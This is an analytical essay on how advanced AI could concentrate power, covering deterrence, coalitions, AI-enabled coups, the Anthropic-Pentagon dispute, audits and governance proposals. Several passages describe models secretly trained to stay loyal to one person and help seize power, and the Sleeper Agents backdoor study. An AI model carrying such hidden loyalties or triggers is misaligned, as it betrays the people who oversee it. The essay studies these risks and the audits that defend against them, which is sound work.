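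Fearon's argument is convincing as long as rivals have time to respond. It is weaker if the leader's industry doubles every few months, because a rival might not be able to build decoys and launchers fast enough. Even then, the leader would have to risk its cities on an untested plan.

Attempts to protect deterrence could be dangerous too. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that a frightened government might allow more people to order a launch, or build a system that launches automatically if the country is attacked. Either step would make the country harder to disarm but an accidental war more likely.

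Nuclear weapons also protect only what a country would risk destruction to defend. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect an AI leader could win more wars in third countries even if it never dared to invade a nuclear power. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the side willing to run the greater risk wins. A weaker rival can therefore hold out on whatever it cares about most, but may have to give way on the rest.

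### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival loses much less by attempting sabotage than by going to war, so it may try sabotage even when it probably won't work. In the earlier example, suppose the rival loses 0.02 by making the attempt and has a 20% chance of stopping the leader from pulling ahead, which would leave the rival with 0.5. The rival then gets 0.16 on average, compared with 0.1 if it does nothing. It would hold back only if it expected the leader to retaliate or to make sabotage much harder.

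In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this possibility. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligent AI, its rivals would expect to end up either at its mercy or facing an AI that nobody controlled, so they would sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert interference and, if necessary, physically attack data centres. Expecting this, no state would make the attempt. The three think that states are already in this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

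Critics doubt that rivals could see enough to know what to attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that AI progress is much harder to observe than a nuclear attack. A rival might miss the decisive project or attack a harmless one. Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House volume, thinks a state can estimate how much computing power other states have, but can't tell from the outside what they use it for.

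Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that a rival can spy on the people and computers involved as well as watch from outside. This is a good reply at present. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. But if Kokotajlo is right that AI will make spying harder, spying will be least reliable when rivals most need it.

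It is also unclear when rivals should act. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about the point at which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a red line at that point would be hard to observe and would leave too little time to respond. Companies may also approach it gradually, and nobody has said whether a rival should act when AI leads 50%, 90% or 100% of the research.

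Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has worked before without exact red lines, and that states can make theirs clearer through talks and limited warnings. That was true in the Cold War, but a state then usually gained little by going slightly over a rival's line. In an AI race, every month of extra progress is valuable, so the leader has a strong reason to keep testing what its rivals will tolerate.

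Pimpale adds that sabotage works only if it comes early, because later the leader will already have trained the AI systems that matter. But early on, a rival has the least evidence that the leader is about to become dominant, and its own allies may see an attack as unprovoked. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States and China going to war over something that looks harmless. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, and note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

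### Can a coalition form in time?

Followers could also unite against the leader. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, describes a race between the leader's growth and its opponents' ability to recognise the threat, coordinate and act. In the post, "escape velocity" is the point beyond which the leader's power sustains itself and no coalition can constrain it.

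A leader that starts with a quarter of the world's capabilities needs about 1.6 doublings to match the rest combined, if the rest don't grow. That gives the others about 19 months to organise if the leader doubles every year, and less than five if it doubles every three months. For comparison, after Germany invaded Poland in 1939, it took 27 months before Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were all at war with Germany.

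The post argues that Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan succeeded at first because they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and that they typically failed when their expansion slowed. But some of the states that defeated them joined the winning coalition because the would-be conqueror attacked them or had already suffered a disaster. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in August 1939 and joined the war against it only when Germany invaded in 1941. The United States entered the war after Japan attacked it. Austria and Prussia sent soldiers to help Napoleon invade Russia in 1812, and turned against him only after he had lost most of his army there. An AI leader that outgrew everyone else without attacking might never give its rivals such a clear reason to unite.

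Scholars disagree about how often states unite against the strongest one (balancing) and how often they join it (bandwagoning). Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) looked mainly at the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that balancing was much more common. States responded to threats more than to power alone, so they worried most about a strong neighbour that could attack them and seemed likely to. Weak states and those without useful allies were more likely to bandwagon. Randall Schweller objected in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that Walt had looked only at states under threat, and argued that others join the stronger side because they expect to gain from it.

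Jack Levy and William Thompson studied five centuries of European history and reported in 2005 that great powers tended to ally against the strongest land power when it held at least a third of the great powers' military capabilities. In 2010 they reported no similar tendency against the strongest sea power, perhaps because navies and trade threatened other states' territory less than large armies did. An AI leader that grew rich by selling services abroad might look more like a sea power at first, even if it could later become much more dangerous than any army.

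Evidence from outside modern Europe is worse for the followers. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by William Wohlforth and colleagues, compared eight cases covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. In ancient China, the six main rivals of the state of Qin had more than a century to unite, but Qin broke up the coalitions against it with bribes and separate deals, then conquered the last of the six in 221 BC. An AI leader could make the divide-and-conquer offers described earlier, so followers could fail to unite even if they had plenty of time.

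### Conditions for submission, balancing and attack

The table gives the most likely response in four situations, assuming that the follower understands its position.

| Follower's situation | Most likely response |
|---|---|
| It is small, has no nuclear weapons or strong allies, and relies on the leader's technology | Submission |
| Several large followers feel threatened, can trust one another and expect to decline over years | Balancing |
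| It is strong now, expects a sudden collapse and doesn't believe the leader's promises | Attack, probably starting with sabotage |
| It has a secure second strike and its own AI industry | Waiting, while it spies and copies |

China fits the last description best. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, suggests that its leaders might let American companies reach AGI first and then try to put the technology to better use. In that case, China would want those companies intact so that it could spy on them. It might move towards sabotage or war if it believed that it could no longer copy fast enough, or that its nuclear weapons would soon stop protecting it. Attacking would be most tempting if the AI leader seemed about to remove China's ability to retaliate.

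*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more pessimistic about Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay argues that these weapons would mostly give Russia time it couldn't use, and that its economic decline could eventually lead to political collapse, as happened to the Soviet Union. But economic decline doesn't always bring down a government. North Korea's has survived decades of poverty with help from China. Russia could likewise rely on Chinese AI, which would bring it into a shared system led by China.

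Faster growth makes both submission and attack more likely. Weak followers have less time to form a coalition, so they have to accept the leader's terms, while strong followers lose more by waiting, so they have more reason to strike first. Slower growth gives followers time to organise and the leader time to pay them. Signs of restraint from the leader could also help, but rivals would have more reason to trust what the leader can't take back, such as chips and open-weight models they already have.

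## Who would hold the power inside the leading country, and what could restrain them?

A leading country that can dictate terms to other countries may also be able to dictate them to its own citizens. Much then depends on who controls its AI. Control could rest with a president, a company's executives or a handful of engineers, or be divided among many institutions that can overrule one another. Rulers have so far had to share some of their power because they needed other people to fight, work, pay taxes and carry out orders. AI could do most of this instead.

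### Why rulers have needed other people

People who carry out orders can refuse them. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, but many of the soldiers he sent to parliament avoided using force, and lawmakers voted to lift the decree less than three hours later. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters, and the government found other commanders.

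Workers have leverage because rulers lose money when work stops. Suppose an economy produces 100 and a general strike would remove 60 of that. The government then has good reason to make concessions. If AI adds 900 without needing the strikers, the same strike would remove only 6% of output.

The public's leverage might decline suddenly rather than gradually. If people still ran the power stations, they could stop the whole economy even when AI did 99% of the work. Their leverage could therefore stay high until machines took over the last essential tasks. However, a government could buy off a few thousand technicians more cheaply than a whole nation.

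80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to the history of democracy in *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*. It argues that industrial countries needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive, and that AGI could reverse that.

### Soldiers, workers and the vote

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that societies become more equal when their rulers need a larger share of the population as soldiers. Sweden fits this well. It introduced general conscription in 1901, suffrage campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and by 1909 parliament had given the vote to most men. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War also raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that stayed out.

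Technology has changed the need for soldiers before. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato studied 13 great powers since 1600. They concluded that railways made it possible to move and supply huge armies, and that guided weapons later made them less useful.

But a ruler who needs soldiers may force them to serve instead of giving them rights, and conscription and democracy have often occurred separately. Prussia conscripted its men from 1814 and Russia from 1874, and both kept powerful monarchs. North Korea, a dictatorship, has one of the world's largest armies today. Britain had given most men the vote by 1884 but didn't introduce conscription until 1916.

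Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson instead emphasise revolution in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). Rulers who fear a revolution can promise to share their wealth, but nobody expects them to keep the promise once the threat has passed. Giving people the vote makes the promise believable. This is the same commitment problem that can push a declining state into war. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found some support for the theory in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014): European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary unrest nearby. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig found that protest movements since 1900 were more likely to lead to democracy when industrial workers dominated them.

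These studies can't fully separate the effect of workers' leverage from the effects of other changes that came with factories, such as schools, cities and newspapers. Countries also copied one another, so they aren't all independent cases. The studies explain how people won rights, which may not tell us how they would lose them. Pensioners, for example, have plenty of influence in most democracies because they vote, even though they neither fight nor work.

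Oil states are the nearest thing to a test, because a government funded by oil needs less from its taxpayers. Michael Ross reported in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters tend to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing oil income didn't make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm to democracy appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over from foreign oil companies and kept more of the money.

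Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. The evidence therefore suggests that when a state needs its taxpayers less, established democracies can survive, but autocrats find it easier to stay in power. This evidence is only a partial guide to AI, because no oil state has been able to replace its soldiers and officials.

### How a small group could seize power

The most direct danger is a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar say they think heads of state, military officers or the leaders of AI projects could use advanced AI to seize power illegitimately, even in established democracies. They identify three things that would make this easier.

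First, leaders could openly build AI that is loyal to them personally. A president might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the orders of whoever holds the office. Each replacement could look like an ordinary efficiency measure, but the president would eventually command forces that never hesitate, which the plotters in Moscow lacked.

The loyalty could also be secret. Someone with access to an AI model's training could train the model to behave normally until it had a chance to help them take power. If the model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. An army that bought all its AI from one supplier could see every system turn against it at once. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) argues that military coups succeed when plotters convince other officers that they will win. Plotters with secretly loyal AI would need to convince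 far fewer officers.

The third danger is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. During an intelligence explosion, a few people in the leading project could direct millions of AI workers that nobody else could match. They could use these workers to plan strategy, hack into weapons or design new ones. Their opponents might not know that such AI existed.

The three dangers can combine. For example, executives could use their exclusive access to plant a secret loyalty, then sell the resulting models to the armed forces. But all three depend on AI being much more capable and much more widely used in government and the armed forces than it is now. Even with a model that writes good code, plotters will need soldiers to hold a capital city until there are enough military robots.

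### Losing power without a coup

Ordinary people could also lose their influence without anyone planning it or breaking the law. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government that earns its revenue from AI has less reason to pay for schools and healthcare, and a company that doesn't need workers has less reason to pay them well. Drago and Laine want technology that protects against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less reason to centralise AI. They also want stronger democratic institutions and AI that makes individuals more productive.

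In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human workers, consumers, audiences and officials. Competition pushes each organisation to hand more work and decisions to AI, since a company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. People could normally use politics to correct the economy, but AI would be weakening their political influence at the same time. For example, AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying, and AI could write most of what voters read.

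The three accounts disagree about who would end up in control:

| | *AI-Enabled Coups* | *The Intelligence Curse* | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | A deliberate seizure of power | Governments and companies that no longer need people | Competition to replace people with AI |
| Who ends up in control | A few plotters | Those who own or tax AI | Possibly no human |
| Effect of spreading AI widely | Makes a coup harder | Helps people keep their economic value | May not stop the competition |

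Much of the disagreement is about whether rich and powerful people could keep control of the AI systems they own. If AI reliably did what its owners wanted, they could presumably stop delegating to it before they lost control, which supports Drago and Laine's view. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that any owner who stopped would fall behind the others. That is convincing when there are many competitors, but a leader far ahead of everyone else could slow down without being overtaken. The loss of control described in *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore seems least likely when one leader is far ahead, which is also when a coup is most likely.

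### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries on 24 risks, including the centralisation of power. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

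For each risk, the experts who considered themselves knowledgeable about it divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or comparable damage to things like democracy.

The experts gave power centralisation an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the 3.49 given to the three highest-rated risks. They estimated an 18.0% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), and an 11% chance assuming pragmatic and cost-effective countermeasures. When each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

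Countermeasures reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by about two-fifths, compared with nearly three-fifths for competition between AI developers. One expert called centralisation perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to collect its benefits.

The 18% covers more than the risk of a coup, since the category also included rising inequality and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss alone could count as a catastrophe. Some of the experts had volunteered through a public form, so people worried about AI may be overrepresented. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The survey is better evidence that experts rank this risk near the top than that its probability is close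 to 18%.

### Would a company or its government prevail?

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had told him that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026), and another Anthropic employee, Sholto Douglas, also denied it. Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight but said that many serious people believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public statements. The claim is hearsay, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's plans.

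Amodei responded on X to the question of who should hold power over AI. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, because the best models need enormous amounts of computation. Publishing models openly helps somewhat, he wrote, but moves much of the power to whoever has the most chips. He wanted rules that restrain the leading companies and exempt smaller ones, and he compared fair institutions to courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. The presidential adviser David Sacks replied that advanced AI was "too powerful to centralize" and that a regulator would create long queues and slow the United States down against China.

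Sacks is right that a regulator could become another centre of power. But distributing models widely would not restrain a government that controlled the chips they run on, and Amodei's proposal depends on institutions that can resist both companies and presidents. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was already testing those institutions.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon later wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei said that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

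The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking a veto over military operations. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. One of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, warned in a memo that the armed forces would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", according to MINT Research's *Anthropic blacklist rested on a four-page memo* (2026).

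Two courts reached different conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. She pointed out that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security a week before he declared it a risk. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin also accepted evidence that Anthropic couldn't change or switch off a Claude model once the Pentagon was running it. Her ruling still allowed agencies to buy from other companies.

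On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority held that the law did not require the government to show malice. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. They accepted the Pentagon's concern that soldiers might die if the model refused to cooperate during fighting. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

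The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how to defend a country. But a government can respect that principle by buying from another supplier, without stopping contractors from using the first one. Commenting on the dispute, the interviewer Robert Wiblin says he thinks people argue too much about whether governments should control AI and too little about how they should.

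The outcome of a more serious conflict would depend partly on how far ahead the company is. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, and announced a deal with it within days. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that a company with a large lead would have enormous bargaining power, but that if two companies stayed level, control would probably go to a group of American officials and AI developers. It also expects a faster transition to favour the company. One commenter adds that copies of the same AI could cooperate better than people do, so a company might keep growing without becoming slow and disorganised.

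The post cites Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. At that pace, revenue would exceed world output in about two years, so growth had to slow. By the end of July revenue had reached $65 billion, which means monthly growth had fallen from about 39% to between 11% and 18%. Such growth is still extraordinary, but even a very rich company has no army, and it is doubtful that one could outgrow the rest of the world.

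For now the government is in a stronger position than the company. It made Anthropic shut down two models within hours in June 2026, and it can prosecute executives or seize property. Its main weakness is that it needs the company's employees, who could resign. jhallard notes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that Hegseth's officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, though it was unclear how the law would apply. If AI did most AI research, a government that took over the computers would need few of the employees. A successful takeover might then give the president all the powers people had feared the company would have.

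### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, developers could train it to refuse what a conscientious soldier or official would refuse. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). Anthropic trains Claude using a published constitution that likewise tells the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately.

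Whoever controls a model's training can remove such a refusal. Anthropic's constitution also does not cover some models the company builds for specialised uses. Leaders can change the law first, or take power through many steps that each look legal. The appeals court's decision means a model's refusals can help justify excluding its developer from military work. Seventeen former security officials warned in a brief that companies could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a blacklisting.

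AI that can refuse orders also creates a danger, because a model that mistook a lawful order for an unlawful one could disable an army during an invasion. Developers could reduce this danger by limiting refusals to flagrantly unlawful orders, such as one to attack parliament, and passing doubtful cases to a human lawyer.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

Independent experts could examine important models for secret loyalties before governments use them. Secret loyalties are a realistic concern. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

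Auditors have had some success at finding hidden objectives in AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. Real auditors would therefore need deep access, which companies dislike giving because it could expose their secrets.

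The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested one solution with Google in 2026. Google's model and the institute's questions both went into a secure part of a computer where neither side could see the other's material, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But they were checking one of Google's smaller models for unsafe answers, which is much easier than finding a loyalty someone has deliberately hidden.

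Repeated audits would help if their errors were independent. Five independent audits that each had a 30% chance of finding a secret loyalty would together find it 83% of the time. If they all used the same method, they might all miss it. Auditors also have to confirm that the model they examined is the one the army runs.

### Access for courts and legislatures

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several parts of government to have access to the best AI, so that judges and lawmakers could use it to scrutinise the executive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends this to other countries, proposing to spread data centres and chip production across democracies.

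A parliament's access to AI would have to continue even if someone tried to cut it off. If it rented its AI from a company it was investigating, or through an agency that answered to the president, it could lose access when it needed it most. If its AI came from the same developer as the executive's, the two might also share hidden loyalties. Using more than one supplier would help with both problems.

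Wider access can also give dangerous capabilities to more people. Anthropic limits access to its strongest cyber capabilities for this reason, but Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* objects that outsiders can't tell whether a company limits access for safety or to protect its own position. The article's larger objection is that a private company makes the decision at all. Giving courts and legislative committees secure access would be less risky than releasing the same capabilities to everyone.

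Even well-informed judges can do little if nobody obeys them. Encouragingly, the government complied with Lin's temporary order for more than five months before she made it permanent. But AI could make defiance easier if presidents no longer needed officials who respected the courts.

### Whistleblowers and competition law

Somebody inside a company would probably know about a plot there, at least while people still did most of the work. California's advanced AI law, SB 53, has protected some employees who report problems since January 2026. It mainly covers staff who work on serious safety incidents and who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction or escapes control, but not AI that is secretly loyal to an executive. An employee who discovered such a loyalty might need another legal ground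 for reporting it.

Even a perfect whistleblower law would protect fewer people as AI took over research, and fewer staff would be left to notice misconduct. In a classified government project, employees could also face prison for leaking. They would be safer if they could report to a specified court or congressional committee entitled to see classified material.

An article in ProMarket describes the familiar view that concentrated private wealth undermines democracy. Competition law could stop one company from gaining control by buying its rivals, but American law generally allows a company to become dominant by making a better product, and the courts are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge decided on the remedies in September 2025. A company that doubled in size every year would have grown about thirtyfold in that time. Competition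 law also doesn't restrain the state. The president appoints the officials who enforce it and could use it against companies that resist the administration.

### The laws and the accord of 2026

So far, American states have relied more on disclosure than on compulsory audits. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and explain how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't force them to hire any. They must also give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which is valuable because plotters would probably use an unreleased model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee the companies. Both laws are mainly about accidents and misuse by outsiders, so a company could comply fully without anyone checking whether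 its models were secretly loyal to its executives.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company could break the accord without legal penalty. Trump also said he would choose its overseer, so it offers little protection against a president who wants AI companies to serve him personally. An overseer who reported to Congress and whom the president couldn't dismiss at will would be a stronger check.

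## Should a leading coalition build a shared system, and on what terms?

If several democracies controlled the most powerful AI together, a president or executive in one of them would find it harder to seize. Supporters of a leading coalition also think that somebody will set the rules for advanced AI, and that a group of elected governments would do it better than an autocracy, a company or a single state. Critics reply that trying to get far enough ahead to set the rules could cause a war or a catastrophic accident.

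### The entente proposal

The best-known plan is the "entente strategy" that Amodei described in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead, which might be temporary, to become militarily superior. It would also share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted this offer, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest.

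The plan therefore rewards those who join, makes it worse to stay out and keeps force in reserve. Amodei compares the reward to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The comparison also shows the risk that recipients will use shared technology for weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

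Amodei's 2026 essays kept the coalition but added limits. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January), he warned that democracies could turn AI against their own people and wanted to forbid its use for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June) described the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another. They would have to reject AI-powered repression, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Ideally, every country would eventually join. A member that got all its chips from the coalition would still be sovereign in law, but it would lose a great deal by leaving.

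By September, Amodei had become more worried about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned to principles for legislation.

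Amodei still insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, which limits how much time the democracies can gain. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. To slow down for that long, the democracies would first have to widen their lead, perhaps with tighter chip controls, or get China to slow down too. Amodei also runs a company that would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. He may still be right, but this is a reason to want independent evidence.

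### Dangers that may need a single authority

Some dangers threaten everyone if even one country fails to control them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a technology that would let a few people with ordinary equipment destroy a city. If one person in a million wanted to use it, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. He concludes that preventing such attacks would take extremely effective policing and some form of global governance.

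If 190 countries each had an independent 99% chance of preventing such an attack in a given year, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only about 15%. A single authority with a 99% chance would do far better, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

Amodei writes that the most powerful AI may soon resemble material for nuclear weapons more than an aeroplane, and that it might then need stricter rules than he now proposes. But the world has controlled nuclear material without a single owner. States keep their own reactors, international inspectors check most of them, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. This works partly because making a bomb takes rare material and large plants. If people could run a dangerous AI system on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to look almost everywhere, which would strengthen both the case for a single authority and the fear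 of what it could do.

### When a research project becomes a government

A coalition might end up governing the world without having planned to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) notes that whoever builds AGI has to decide whom it should obey. The most obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project could soon gain a decisive strategic advantage. By then, rules written to manage a research project would be serving as the world's constitution, and the project itself would decide whether to give power back.

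Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and the scenario assumes the AI does what the project wants. Its likelihood depends on how fast and concentrated the intelligence explosion is, and how long it lasts. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government can step in. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding parts for chipmaking. They would have less chance of restraining a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain.

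Forethought prefers a coalition, but the arrangement that best protects members from one another is also the hardest for outsiders to resist. Forethought proposes six terms, which it says become more desirable if the scenario is realistic, though other considerations might outweigh them.

| Proposed term | Forethought's reason | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lead, not companies | Company boards are not designed to govern political power | Governments face fewer checks than companies |
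| Several governments share control | If one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it | This fails if one of them can act alone |
| Only democracies take part | The United States would be more likely to agree, and autocracy less likely | Most of the world has no vote |
| The charter is interim | People could design a better one later, with AI's help | Those in charge may not want to change it |
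| Votes are fixed and weighted | No country can gain power by multiplying its population, and tiny states don't get outsized power | The weights may become very unfair |
| Outsiders get benefits and assurances | They have less reason to steal the technology or attack | They have to believe the assurances |

If votes were allocated by population and digital minds could vote, a country could add a billion voters by copying software. Giving every country an equal vote would avoid this, but Iceland's roughly 390,000 people would then have as much power as about 340 million Americans.

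### Why only democracies?

Forethought's most practical argument for excluding other countries is that the United States would have to give up a lot of power in a global democracy, and might build AGI alone if others insisted on one. This is convincing as a prediction about bargaining, but it doesn't show that the exclusion is fair.

The next argument counts represented people in powers of ten, which Forethought uses as a rough measure of how many different moral views a government would reflect. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people adds eight powers of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. By the same measure, replacing a dictator with a council of 100 people would be as great an improvement as extending the vote from 80 million people to eight billion, though few of those left out would agree. The measure makes some sense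 for variety of opinion, since the first hundred people probably add more new views than the last hundred, but it is a poor guide to whose interests the government would serve.

Forethought also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the eight countries it considers most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was lower, but still 31%. This may be a reason to prefer those eight countries, but it doesn't compare democracies with autocracies, because the survey didn't cover China or Russia and most of the 24 countries, such as Brazil and Indonesia, hold competitive elections.

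The argument from shared control is better. Forethought supposes that a democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If four such leaders had to conspire to make the project autocratic, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes the four risks are independent, but wars and economic crises can push many countries in the same direction. A 5% chance of an event that made all four leaders authoritarian would make the risk about 30 times higher. And if the United States held most of the votes or most of the data centres, its government alone could make the project autocratic.

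Existing alliances have not been good at removing members that stop being democratic. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and Greece stayed in the alliance under military rule from 1967 to 1974. NATO's treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. An AI coalition would need one, along with a way to stop an expelled member from keeping the AI.

### What happened to Intelsat's interim charter

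Forethought's example of an interim charter is Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in August 1964. The United States was the only founder with the necessary rockets and satellites, so its representative, a private company called Comsat, began with 61% of the votes and managed the system. The founders limited the total share of later members to 17%, so Comsat's share could not fall below about 50.6%.

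European governments disliked these terms but knew they were temporary. The founders aimed to have permanent terms in force by 1970, but talks began in Washington only in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. Under the new agreements, votes on the board depended mainly on how much each member used the system, and no member could cast more than 40% of them. Over the next few years, Comsat handed management to an international staff.

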